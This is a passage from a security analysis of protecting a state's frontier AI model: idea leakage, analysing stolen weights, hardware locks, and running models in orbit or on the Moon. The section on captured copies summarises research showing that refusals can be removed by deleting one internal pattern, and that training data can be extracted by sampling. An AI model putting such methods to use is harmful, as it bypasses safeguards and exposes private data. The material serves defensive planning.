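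At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. This would rule out having a few senior researchers carry ideas between teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the rule is particularly hard to apply in AI, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several fields. Their experts also disagreed about whether shielding and soundproofing were worth the money. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted it, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered these measures essential against states. A project defending against states should give more weight to the intelligence experts, who know more about how states spy.

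Researchers who change jobs spread ideas without any spying. Even if they take no files to a rival, they remember which approaches worked and which wasted time. Knowing what failed may be as useful as knowing what worked, and it is even harder to prove that someone has used it.

### A short idea and its value

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. For a given amount of computing power, they recommended training on about 20 tokens per weight. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per weight. Its new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much computing power as Gopher and did better on most tests.

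DeepMind also published a formula for predicting a model's error from its size and training data. According to this formula, a model with 35 billion weights and 700 billion training tokens would have matched Gopher. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the smaller model would have needed this share of Gopher's:

(35 × 700) ÷ (280 × 300) ≈ 29%

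The rule, which was short enough for a spy to send in a text message, could therefore have saved 71 percent of the computing power. If the power needed for a given result halves every eight months, that saving equals about 14 months of progress.

### How long an idea stays secret

An idea loses its value when a better method replaces it or when a rival discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some ideas to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They don't estimate how common each kind is, but a few past cases give a range:

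| Secret | First known inside | Others published it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to train reasoning models | OpenAI, by September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | At least 4 months |
| The public-key method now called RSA | GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, 1973 | Three researchers at MIT, 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | IBM, 1974 | Two Israeli researchers, about 1990 | About 16 years |

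OpenAI revealed that its reasoning model existed and how well it did on tests, so rivals knew the approach worked. DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's answers, so it may not have discovered the approach entirely on its own. IBM's secret lasted much longer, partly because few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s. Thousands of researchers now work on similar problems in AI.

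Suppose five rivals each have a 20 percent chance of finding an idea in any year. The chance that none of them finds it is:

- 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% after one year
- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% after two years

Real rivals aren't independent, because they read the same papers and can all miss the same thing. Influential advice from 2020 encouraged developers to build oversized models, and nobody published the correction for two years. A developer that had found the correction privately would have held a valuable secret throughout that time.

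A state should therefore expect most of its ideas to stay secret for a year or two at best, with a few lasting much longer. Nobody can reliably predict which ones will last, but the state can avoid giving hints. From a press release about a surprising new ability, every rival laboratory can learn where to look. If the state must announce the ability, it can leave out the date, the cost and the size of the machine, since each helps an outsider guess the method.

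The most expensive measures, such as housing staff on site, make sense only for a small group working on ideas unusually far ahead of those of competitors. Applying these measures to everyone would slow research, and the project needs new ideas because its old ones will leak or lose their value.

### What an analyst can read from a captured copy

A rival may get a copy of the model by stealing the file or capturing a vehicle that carries it. A rival that can read the weights can soon work out the architecture, because the file consists of tables of numbers whose sizes match the steps of the calculation. A table with 200,000 rows and 16,000 columns probably means that the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a hidden state of 16,000 numbers. If 96 groups of tables have the same shapes, the model probably has 96 layers. Deleting the labels on the tables hardly slows an experienced engineer.

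The analyst can then run the model to find out what it can do and to watch its internal calculations. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 openly available models depended largely on a single pattern in these calculations, and that removing the pattern made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. A state therefore can't rely on the safeguards in a copy that an enemy controls.

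A captured copy is also very well suited to distillation, which trains a student model on the copy's outputs. The analyst can see the probability of every possible next token, which gives the student more to learn from than the chosen token alone. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, generating 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $80,000.

For a government, the traces of training data may be the most damaging loss. Models memorise some passages, especially those that appear many times. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage an average probability of 95 percent, it will reproduce the whole passage about once in 13 attempts:

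0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

At 30 percent per token, the chance is less than one in 10²⁶. An analyst can therefore generate large amounts of text and look for passages to which the model assigns unusually high probability. In 2021, Carlini and other colleagues checked 1,800 such passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 and confirmed that 604 came from its training data, including people's names and phone numbers.

Most documents that appear only once in the training data are much harder to recover than repeated ones. Even an analyst who already has a document often can't tell whether the model was trained on it. A state can reduce the risk of recovery by removing duplicates from the training data. It should keep the names of agents and similar secrets out of the data, and let the model look them up in a separate, guarded database when an authorised user needs them.

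### What stays hard to recover

The weights don't reveal the full training method. Training produces them through a long series of small adjustments, and nobody knows how to reverse these to recover the data and settings used. The weights also contain no record of the texts the builders rejected, the experiments that failed or the software that kept thousands of chips working together.

Openly released models show how hard it is to work out a model's training, even with its weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1's weights with a paper explaining the main steps of its training. Within days, the AI company Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to reconstruct the missing data and training code. The paper gave its engineers more to work with than a thief would have, but they still had to run their own experiments. A rival state with good researchers could also reconstruct how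 a stolen model was trained, and would save time by testing its attempts against that model.

### Disguising the model

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it works as before but is harder to understand. Many different sets of weights give the same answers, so an owner can also do this to a model. Suppose one step of a model multiplies a number by 2, replaces any negative result with zero and multiplies by 3. Multiplying by 1 at the start and by 6 at the end gives the same answer for every input:

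3 × max(0, 2x) = 6 × max(0, x)

An owner could make millions of changes that disguise the model. These might confuse an analyst comparing two versions to find out what the builders changed. But a thief can run the disguised model without understanding it, and can immediately use it to train another model. The architecture is also hard to hide, because the thief can watch which calculations the model performs.

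Cryptographers have stronger methods, including ways to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. These would typically make a large language model run thousands of times slower, or worse. A state could perhaps use them for one small, especially secret part of a calculation, but not for a whole frontier model.

### Locking the model to its hardware

A hardware lock is meant to stop the model from running on any hardware other than its own. The crudest kind is a program that checks the chip's serial number before it starts, but a competent engineer can delete the check. Encrypting the weights with a key held inside the chip is far better, although the lock then depends on how well the chip resists physical attack.

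Another approach is to lock the model by altering it so that it gives sensible answers only when it receives a secret number from the chip. If the lock damages only a few layers, a thief might repair the model with brief retraining, as Brown and colleagues repaired their compressed model. Changing most of the weights would make the model harder to repair, but the chip would have to undo those changes during the calculation without exposing the restored weights.

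Manufacturers can also build the weights permanently into a chip's circuits, which leaves no file to copy. A state laboratory with good microscopes might still read the weights from a captured chip. The owner would also have to replace the chip to update the model. The method could suit a small model that recognises ships or aircraft and rarely changes.

For equipment near the front, the army could require the model to receive a new key by radio every day. A captured drone would stop being useful once its key expired, unless the enemy had already extracted the weights. However, the enemy could disable working drones by jamming the radio. Longer-lasting keys would reduce that danger but would give the enemy more time with anything it captured.

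In equipment that an enemy might capture, a state should therefore use only models it can accept losing. Even a small model may be too capable to risk, because the state will often have distilled it from its best model. Before sending it out, the builders should test which of the larger model's abilities it has inherited. If it can do too much, they should retrain it using only examples of the tasks it needs to perform.

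## Running the system in orbit or on the Moon

The main attraction of running a secret AI in orbit or on the Moon is that nobody can walk up to a satellite and open its case. The AI's security would still depend partly on who could reach it by radio or with a weapon. But a state first has to know whether a large AI computer can work there at all, without air to cool it or a technician to repair it.

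### What has flown and what companies have announced

In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, an AI chip common in data centres on Earth. According to The Next Web, Starcloud ran Google's small language model Gemma on it the next month and became the first company to train a language model in orbit. The model it trained was tiny and was trained on the works of Shakespeare. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's model Qwen3, as the research group Forethought notes in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

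Tests on the way to the Moon have been more modest. In 2025 Lonestar, a Florida company, sent a small storage unit towards the lunar south pole on a commercial lander. It could store 8 terabytes, enough for four copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. Lonestar tested the unit during the flight, but the lander came down on its side and soon ran out of power.

On 25 November 2026 the FCC, which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's request for up to a million orbital data centres under the name Starmind. Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX has to launch only one satellite by 2033, a tenth of them by 2035 and the rest by 2040. Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). These filings reserve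 radio frequencies and cost little compared with building the satellites.

SpaceX plans to launch the first prototypes of its AI1 computing satellite in early 2027, Notebookcheck reports. Each would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average, about 170 times what one H100 draws. Nvidia has designed the Kyber Galaxy, a computer with 72 accelerators, for these satellites, with a launch planned for 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). Google has booked a rocket for Project Suncatcher, its plan for clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips, according to a November report (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

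### Getting rid of the heat

On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a computer. In a vacuum, heat can leave only as infrared light, so a satellite pumps coolant past its chips and out to large flat panels that radiate the heat into space. The amount depends on the panel's temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) raised to the fourth power. A panel at 330 kelvin, or 57 °C, that radiates from both sides and emits 90 percent of the theoretical maximum gets rid of:

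2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴ ≈ 1,200 watts per square metre

Radiator panels can shed about 1,200 watts of heat per square metre. A 120-kilowatt rack, enough to run a finished frontier model, therefore needs 100 square metres of panel. A 100-megawatt training site needs about 83,000 square metres, or a square nearly 290 metres on each side.

These figures ignore heat that the panels absorb from the Sun and the Earth. Forethought puts that at about 137 watts per square metre for a panel with white reflective paint, which would raise the required area by about an eighth. The smaller result is close to the radiator area of a real design, AI1, which has up to 110 square metres according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. At the computers' peak draw of 150 kilowatts, those panels would have to run about ten degrees hotter than in the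 calculation above. They couldn't run much hotter than that, because today's accelerators slow down at around 83 °C and the coolant has to stay well below that temperature.

Cooling a rack in orbit looks like a solvable problem, although nobody has yet deployed radiators on the scale of the training site. Critics often cite the International Space Station, which needs 422 square metres of radiator to shed roughly 70 kilowatts. Its radiators are old, and they run very cold because the station's ammonia coolant serves a crew as well as machines. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a panel at 250 kelvin needs about three times the area of one at 330 kelvin to emit the same heat.

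### Power from the Sun

Most designs use a dawn-dusk orbit, in which the satellite follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight almost all the time. Sunlight there delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that turn 30 percent of it into electricity produce:

1,361 × 0.30 ≈ 408 watts per square metre

The rack then needs about 290 square metres of panels and the training site 245,000, or nearly a quarter of a square kilometre. Cells that efficient are expensive. AI1 gets 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square metre, according to Quartz (2026), so it needs 600 square metres of panels. The lower output per square metre suggests that it uses cheaper silicon cells.

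Cheap cells also wear out faster in space. Forethought assumes they lose 8 percent of their output each year, so AI1's 150 kilowatts would fall to 99 after five years. That is less than the 120 kilowatts its computers draw on average when new. But if 9 percent of the accelerators fail each year, the remaining ones will need only about 75 kilowatts by then.

### Mass and launch cost

Forethought's figures for solar panels and radiators cover most of the weight of a 120-kilowatt satellite. The Earth version of a full 72-accelerator rack weighs about 1.5 tonnes, and the space version is a third of the size and weight, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

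| Part | Light design | Heavy design |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1.0 tonne | 2.1 tonnes |
| Radiators | 0.3 tonnes | 0.7 tonnes |
| Computers | 0.5 tonnes | 1.5 tonnes |
| Total | 1.8 tonnes | 4.3 tonnes |

The frame, thrusters, laser links and shielding add to this, so 2 to 5 tonnes is a fair range for the total. SpaceX promises 70 kilowatts per ton on its *Starmind* page, or about 2.1 tonnes for an AI1 at peak power. It can achieve that only if all the main parts weigh close to their lowest estimates. With radiators as heavy as the space station's, the cooling alone would weigh more than 9 tonnes.

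Researchers are trying to reduce the weight further. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a preliminary radiator weighing about 5 kilograms for every 2 kilowatts, or 300 kilograms for the rack. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting the chips between the solar cells and the radiator in a single panel. That removes a separate structure, but a 4-square-metre panel would power only about one accelerator, so a trillion-parameter model would have to be spread over at least twenty panels.

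Forethought puts today's launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. SpaceX's public target for Starship, its large new rocket, is $100, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. For the two worked sizes, that gives:

| | 120-kilowatt rack | 100-megawatt training site |
|---|---|---|
| Radiators | 100 m² | 83,000 m² |
| Solar panels | 290 m² | 245,000 m² |
| Mass | 2 to 5 tonnes | 1,700 to 4,200 tonnes |
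| Launch at $1,500 per kilogram | $3 million to $7.5 million | $2.5 billion to $6.3 billion |
| Launch at $100 per kilogram | $200,000 to $500,000 | $170 million to $420 million |

A state that wanted to launch quickly could buy a whole Falcon 9 flight from SpaceX for about $74 million. The rocket lifts about 23 tonnes to low orbit, and somewhat less to a dawn-dusk orbit, so one flight could carry several racks, even heavy ones.

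The training site would weigh four to ten times as much as the International Space Station, which took more than a decade to assemble. Starship could carry it in 12 to 28 flights if each lifted 150 tonnes. But Canales (2026) points out in *Starmind* that Starship has reached orbit only twice. The $100 price also requires SpaceX to recover and reuse both halves of the rocket about ten times.

### Radiation

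Radiation slowly builds up electric charge inside chips until they fail, and a single particle can change a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Cumulative radiation damage depends mostly on altitude. Forethought estimates a yearly dose of about 150 rads at 550 kilometres behind a centimetre of aluminium, or 750 rads over a five-year life. When Google fired a proton beam at its Trillium AI chip, the memory first behaved irregularly at 2,000 rads, and the chip survived 15,000 without permanent failure, so the margin at 550 kilometres is comfortable. At 800 kilometres the dose rises to between 1,000 and 2,000 rads a year, and the same memory might start to malfunction within one or two years. Canales reports that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all of its satellites above 600 kilometres. A secret system that has to last would need thicker shielding there.

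Changing a single bit can ruin a number. In a common 16-bit format, for example, it can turn 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸. In orbit, an accelerator like the H100 would have hundreds of bits changed each day. Its memory stores extra check bits that let it correct a single error automatically, and Forethought expects only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per accelerator each year.

A rack of 72 accelerators would have between one error every 17 months and seven a year, and the operator can fix each one by reloading the weights from storage. A 100-megawatt site would have about 60,000 accelerators and between two and sixteen such errors a day. Each error could stop a training run or, if nobody noticed it, spread through the weights, so engineers would have to save checkpoints more often. The evidence comes from tests on a few chips, so the true rates for thousands in orbit could be higher.

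### Repairs and ageing chips

Meta recorded 419 failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours. At that rate, a site with 60,000 accelerators would have a failure about every 50 minutes. A technician can replace the broken part on Earth, but in orbit it stays broken, and the share of the solar panels and radiators that served it goes unused.

Forethought assumes that 9 percent of accelerators fail each year, which leaves:

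0.91⁵ ≈ 62% after five years

That means about 45 of a rack's original 72 chips would still work. The trillion-parameter model needs at least 20, so a rack that could run three copies at launch could still run two at the end. A broken pump or power converter could disable the whole satellite, so AI1 has redundant pumping loops. A state that depends on the system should have at least three satellites in orbit, preferably launched on different rockets.

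Debris is a smaller worry for a satellite of this size. Forethought found no confirmed Starlink failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. A 100-megawatt structure is a much larger target, and an impact that a Starlink satellite would survive could puncture one of the structure's coolant pipes. The structure would need many separate cooling loops so that a single leak didn't shut it down.

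Chips also become outdated. Forethought expects new ones to do five to ten times as much work per watt every few years, so an operator would replace a satellite after about five years even if it still worked. That schedule suits a finished model that rarely changes, but it is a serious drawback for a project trying to train the world's best model, because a rival on the ground can install new chips as soon as they arrive.

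### Links between satellites

Training needs much faster connections than running a model does. In the earlier example of training at several sites, each site had to share a 2-terabyte result after every round, and a full run took 100,000 rounds. If every satellite carries one rack, the exchanges alone would take:

| Connection | Speed | One exchange | 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast laser link between satellites today | 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 185 days |
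| Link proposed for Suncatcher | 2 terabits per second | 8 seconds | 9 days |
| One 400-gigabit cable per accelerator on Earth | 29 terabits per second | 0.6 seconds | 15 hours |

Engineers can reduce this delay by sending results while the chips are still calculating, but real exchanges also move more data than this simple sum assumes. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Google's paper on Suncatcher, proposes flying the satellites close together because laser links can carry more data over short distances. The satellites might be only a few hundred metres apart, so the operator would have to keep hundreds of them in formation without a collision.

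Starcloud's long-term design avoids the problem by docking modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine and connecting them with cables. Three modules would supply the training site. Nobody has assembled anything like it in orbit. Very long solar panels also tend to sway, which makes it harder to steer the structure away from debris.

Alternatively, the satellites could share results only once every 500 rounds, as in the earlier courier example. Today's laser links could then handle all the exchanges in about nine hours, although this method is still unproven for frontier models. Each satellite would have to store the whole model and the running records that training keeps for every weight. Together, these often take up 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, which a rack of Nvidia's Rubin-generation accelerators, with 288 gigabytes each, could just about hold.

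Researchers disagree about whether computing in space will first be used to train AI models or to run finished ones. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, predicts that training will come first, because a training run does not need quick answers from the ground. Forethought expects running finished models to come first, because a single satellite can answer a question on its own. Forethought has the better argument, because training needs fast links between chips even though it can tolerate delays in messages to Earth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) also identifies communication between satellites as a constraint on computing in orbit.

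### On the Moon

Light takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, compared with a few milliseconds for a satellite in low orbit. An analyst waiting for a written answer would hardly mind. An AI agent that has to look something up on Earth 1,000 times in a row would spend 43 minutes waiting for signals. The delay makes no difference to training if all the chips are on the Moon.

Night is a much bigger problem, because at most places on the Moon it lasts about two weeks. To keep the rack running, batteries would have to store:

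120 kilowatts × 354 hours ≈ 42 megawatt-hours

Batteries to run the computer through the lunar night would weigh about 210 tonnes at 200 watt-hours per kilogram, at least 40 times as much as the satellite that does the same work in orbit. The training site would need 177,000 tonnes of batteries. The operator could switch the computer off at night, but that would halve the work it does, and it would still need heating while the ground outside fell below −150 °C.

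The lunar day also makes cooling difficult. Near the equator, the ground reaches about 120 °C at noon and radiates heat at the equipment. An upright radiator at 330 kelvin would absorb about as much heat from the ground as it gave off. The operator would have to lay the radiator panels flat and insulate them from below, so that only the top side radiated heat. This would double the panel area needed to about 200 square metres, even before accounting for heat from sunlight. Moon dust would also settle on the panels and reduce the heat they give off.

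Some ridges near the lunar poles avoid the worst of this. The Sun stays close to the horizon there and shines for most of the year, and the ground is much cooler. If the longest dark spell lasted 100 hours, the rack would still need 60 tonnes of batteries, while today's commercial landers carry roughly a hundred kilograms. Astrobotic, an American lander company, has quoted $1.2 million per kilogram. At that price, even a 2-tonne computer would cost $2.4 billion to deliver.

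A nuclear reactor would work through the lunar night. In August 2025 NASA set a goal of putting a reactor of at least 100 kilowatts on the Moon by 2030. One that size could almost power the rack, but the training site would need a thousand of them. For the rest of this decade, the Moon is suitable for storing an encrypted backup and perhaps for running a small model, while low orbit can do more for far less money.

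### Why the cost estimates disagree

NSDPI and Forethought both estimated the five-year cost of a gigawatt of computing, which is ten times the size of the training site. Forethought's estimate included $25.6 billion for the computers, which the table subtracts because NSDPI's estimate left them out.

| Estimate, without computers | Launch price per kilogram | On Earth | In orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
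| NSDPI, present satellites | $1,600 | $16.6 billion | $135.6 billion |
| NSDPI, optimistic | $30 | $16.6 billion | $15.4 billion |
| Forethought, cautious | $250 | $11 billion to $17 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Forethought, middle | $100 | $11 billion to $17 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Forethought, optimistic | $50 | $11 billion to $17 billion | $4.7 billion |

The estimates are similar for Earth but differ for space. Launch accounts for more than half of NSDPI's highest figure. If the launch price fell to $1 per kilogram, the total would still be $58.9 billion, more than three times the cost on Earth. Most of the remainder is the cost of the satellites, which NSDPI prices at $22 per watt based on a current Starlink model built for communications.

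NSDPI's figure is probably too high for a system designed for computing. It assumes that the satellites are in sunlight only 60 percent of the time, even though the same study recommends an orbit with nearly constant sunlight. It also uses $1,600 per kilogram as the launch price for a fully reusable Starship, while Forethought gives almost the same price for rockets flying today. Forethought's middle estimate may be too low, because it depends on a reusable rocket that doesn't exist yet and on radiators that nobody has flown.

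Canales reviewed four independent models and found that computing in orbit would cost from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on the ground. He previously worked for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's licence, but his range lies between the other two studies' less optimistic estimates and is a reasonable guide for the next few years.

The companies are more optimistic in public than in their legal documents. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. In its filing to list on the stock market, SpaceX warned that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires such warnings, so the filing doesn't show that SpaceX expects to fail.

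### Running a finished model

Commercial viability matters less to a government that wants one very secure computer. At Forethought's price, the computers for a 120-kilowatt rack cost about $3.1 million, and a satellite to carry them would cost $2.6 million at NSDPI's $22 per watt. Three such satellites, launched at today's price, would cost $26 million to $40 million. A custom military version might cost ten times as much, but that would still be far less than a training run that costs billions.

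A state could therefore probably run a frontier model in orbit by about 2030, even if Starship never reaches its promised price. It could also use other rockets, since China's Long March 5 and Europe's Ariane 6 can each lift about 20 tonnes or more to low orbit. The main uncertainty is whether a satellite with this much computing power can work for years without repair. SpaceX's prototypes should provide the first good evidence in 2027, and a cautious government would wait for that evidence before relying on its own system.

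### Training a new model

Training in orbit is much less promising, and 100 megawatts is already small for a frontier project. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its stock market launch, describes its data centres around Memphis as part of a gigawatt-scale training cluster. A gigawatt of data centres in orbit would weigh between 17,000 and 42,000 tonnes and take about 110 to 280 Starship flights to launch. Canales counts about 145 flights a year that American regulators have approved or cleared, so one project could use up to two years' worth. It would then have to replace all the satellites about every five years.

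To train a model in orbit, the builders would need cheap launches, either much faster links between satellites or a training method that works with slow ones, and a way to keep the run going while parts failed every few minutes. All of this may be possible in the 2030s. Until then, a state that wants its best model in orbit has to train it on Earth and either load the weights before launch or transmit them afterwards.

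## Who could still reach a system in space

Even if a satellite can run a finished model, the model may not be safer there. NSDPI argues that physical separation can justify the higher cost of orbital computing for sensitive work such as analysing imagery and intercepted signals. Whether the separation is worth that cost depends on which attackers would have to go into space to reach the model.

### What distance protects against

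On Earth, the people who maintain a running machine can also attack it. A satellite has no technicians on board who could be bribed or carry out a drive, and no building to break into. This matters most for a model in use, because encryption can't hide the weights while the chips are using them.

To touch the machine, a thief would need a spacecraft that can match the satellite's speed, about 7.6 kilometres per second at an altitude of 550 kilometres. In 2020 a Soyuz capsule took about three hours to reach the International Space Station, which was expecting it. The last stretch is slow because a collision could wreck both craft. At 1 metre per second, the final 10 kilometres take:

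10,000 metres ÷ 1 metre per second = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

A good enclosure can erase its keys and memory in less than a second. If the satellite also stores an encrypted copy of the weights, the owner only has to send up a 32-byte key to restart the model after the visiting spacecraft has left.

The warning may be less useful than this suggests, because a rival's satellite can wait nearby for years. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists five years since 2017 in which Russia launched probable prototypes of orbital weapons. Russia put the four most recent prototypes into orbits matching those of American national security satellites.

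The owner also has to decide which approaches justify erasing the keys. An alarm could ignore objects that pass at several kilometres per second and react only to slow ones within a kilometre. That wouldn't work in a cluster whose own satellites fly a few hundred metres apart. A rival could approach every week just to force the owner to shut the AI down.

### What spies can reach before launch

A model trained on Earth is exposed to theft before it is launched. For months its readable weights sit on thousands of chips at a site where people work, and engineers save checkpoints. If training and testing take six months and the state then uses the model in orbit for a year, distance protects the weights during that year, but a spy may have already copied them before launch. While that model is in orbit, the training site starts work on the next one, which is a better target.

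Satellites fail, so the owner also needs backups on the ground. Encrypting these backups and splitting the key among several people gives them the same protection with or without a satellite.

NSDPI suggests training in orbit and sending down only results or smaller, distilled models. If the engineering ever allows that, thieves could no longer get the full weights from a training site on Earth. They could still go after the code, the data and the researchers who know the methods, since these would stay on the ground. A distilled model sent to Earth would also have many of the original's abilities.

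Moving the computer to space would stop a foreign intelligence service from using server-room technicians as spies. The service could still recruit researchers, key holders or the control-room staff who send commands.

The satellite's chips come from the same factories as those used on Earth. Inspectors can examine them until launch, but after that a corrupt chip stays in place for the satellite's whole working life. If investigators discover a new kind of tampering two years later, staff at a site on Earth can open their machines and look for it, but the satellite's operators can't open the satellite.

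A spy service could also reach a satellite on its way from the factory to the launch pad, as the CIA showed with a Soviet spacecraft in transit around 1960. The Soviet Union was touring several countries with an exhibition that included a Lunik, the upper stage of a Moon rocket. Intelligence officers got access to it for about 24 hours and found that it was a real production model, although the Soviets had removed the engine and most of the electronics. They wanted a second look at its factory markings, and *The Kidnapping of the Lunik*, by Finer, a member of the team, describes the operation to get it.

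The Soviets guarded the exhibits day and night during the show, but nobody escorted the truck that took the Lunik to the railway yard afterwards. The CIA stopped the truck, put its driver in a hotel room for the night and took the crate to a rented salvage yard. Four men worked there from about 7:30 in the evening until 4 in the morning. They climbed in through the roof of the crate, undid about 130 bolts and cut a wire with a stamped Soviet seal. Colleagues delivered a duplicate seal before the team finished. At 7 a.m. a Soviet official found the truck waiting at the railway yard and checked the crate in without showing surprise.

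The team learned who had probably built the stage, that it was the fifth one made, and which three firms had supplied electrical parts. According to the CIA's *The Real Star Wars* (2026), examining the Lunik closely helped determine the weight, power and payload limits of the Soviet craft.

A state would guard a secret AI satellite much better than it would a stripped exhibit. But the CIA had more than eight hours with the exhibit, and the *TEE.fail* attack on a server's processor takes only about 15 minutes. In one undisturbed night, an intruder could copy the secret key that the machine uses to prove its identity, or swap a part and replace the seals.

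The owner can reduce the danger by keeping the satellite under constant escort and sending the key that decrypts the weights only once the satellite is in orbit. An intruder who reached the satellite in transit would then find only encrypted files. But any part the intruder hid in the satellite would still go into space, and a spy with a copy of the satellite's identity key might later trick the control room into sending the decryption key to the wrong machine.

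### Ground stations, commands and updates

The best-known attack on a satellite service targeted equipment on the ground, not the satellite. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems that used the KA-SAT satellite went offline across Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, the intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN device, which lets staff connect to a private network from outside. The intruder then reached the network that managed the service and sent legitimate commands to many modems at once, overwriting essential data in their memory. Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacements. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

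Viasat found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the satellite or taken customers' data, so the attack was sabotage rather than theft. But the attacker got the modems to carry out harmful commands by sending those commands from the right network. Someone who took over an AI satellite's control room might similarly order the satellite to transmit the contents of its memory.

Attacks on the space industry are common in wartime. In *The Counterspace Surge*, Samson and Brett (2026) count 161 cyber operations against the industry in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025, about four a month. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* also documents major breaches of the European Space Agency's computers.

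A secret project could build its own ground station and keep it off the internet. The station would then be about as safe as an air-gapped site, but the state would have two places to guard. It might have many more, since a satellite in low orbit stays in view of one station for only about ten minutes at a time. Continuous use requires relay satellites or stations around the world, some on foreign soil. China has negotiated 18 such stations in other countries, according to NSDPI.

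A spy can also listen to the signals between the ground and the satellite. Radio beams widen as they travel. A beam a tenth of a degree across is about 60 kilometres wide when it reaches geostationary orbit, nearly 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites stay above the same point on the ground. Another spacecraft close to the target can therefore receive the same signal.

Two Russian satellites, Luch/Olymp 1 and 2, have been intercepting communications from European satellites since 2014, according to RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026). They have shadowed European communications satellites for months, sometimes from within 5 kilometres. Major General Michael Traut, who heads Germany's military space command, thinks they have probably intercepted commands too. According to the Kyiv Post, a senior European intelligence official said that many European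 satellites use unencrypted commands because they are old.

A new AI satellite should be much harder to hijack this way. Its designers can number every command and attach a code calculated from the command, the number and a secret key. If an attacker records command 5,012 and sends it again, the satellite rejects it because the next valid number is 5,013. If the attacker changes the number, the code no longer matches, and a 128-bit code has too many possible values to guess. This works only if nobody steals the secret key on the ground or finds a weakness in the method.

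Laser links are harder to intercept than radio links because their beams are narrower. After 550 kilometres, a typical laser beam is about 8 metres wide, while the beam from a small radio dish might be 20 kilometres wide. NSDPI adds that any interruption of a laser link is immediately detectable, but its source is a company that sells electronics for space. A spy could also collect stray light beside the receiver without interrupting the link. Clouds block lasers, so the operator needs receivers in several places or a backup radio.

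Jamming drowns a signal in noise. It can cut off the users and block an order to erase the keys, though it doesn't steal anything. The satellite must therefore be able to erase the keys without help from the ground.

Software updates have to travel over the same link. At an air-gapped site, staff can test an update, carry it inside and reinstall the old version by hand if something goes wrong. In orbit, a bad update might disable the satellite for good, and a malicious one could give an attacker control of it. The owner could build the satellite to refuse all updates, but any flaw discovered later would remain for years. A sensible compromise is to make the circuits that control the keys and the transmitter impossible to reprogram and allow signed updates to everything else.

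### A transmitter that nobody can unplug

Distance does not prevent distillation, because the model's answers are equally useful to a rival whether they come from a bunker or a satellite.

Smuggling out the weights may be easier from orbit. A laser link of 100 gigabits per second could send the 2-terabyte model in under three minutes. Guards who suspect a theft at a site on Earth can cut the cable, but if an intruder has taken over a satellite's computers, the owner cannot physically disconnect them. The intruder could also point the transmitter at a foreign antenna, and the owner's receivers might never pick up the stolen data.

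The builders can reduce this risk with a slow transmitter that runs on a separate circuit and switches itself off unless it keeps receiving signed permission from the ground. At 1 kilobit per second, even a copy of the AI compressed to a hundredth of its size would take about as long to send as the satellite would last.

The incoming link can be faster than the outgoing one. At 1 gigabit per second, the owner could upload a new 2-terabyte model in 16,000 seconds, or about 27 passes of ten minutes each. A second transmitter for routine engineering data would need the same limit as the first, or a thief would use it instead.

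### Approach, docking and capture

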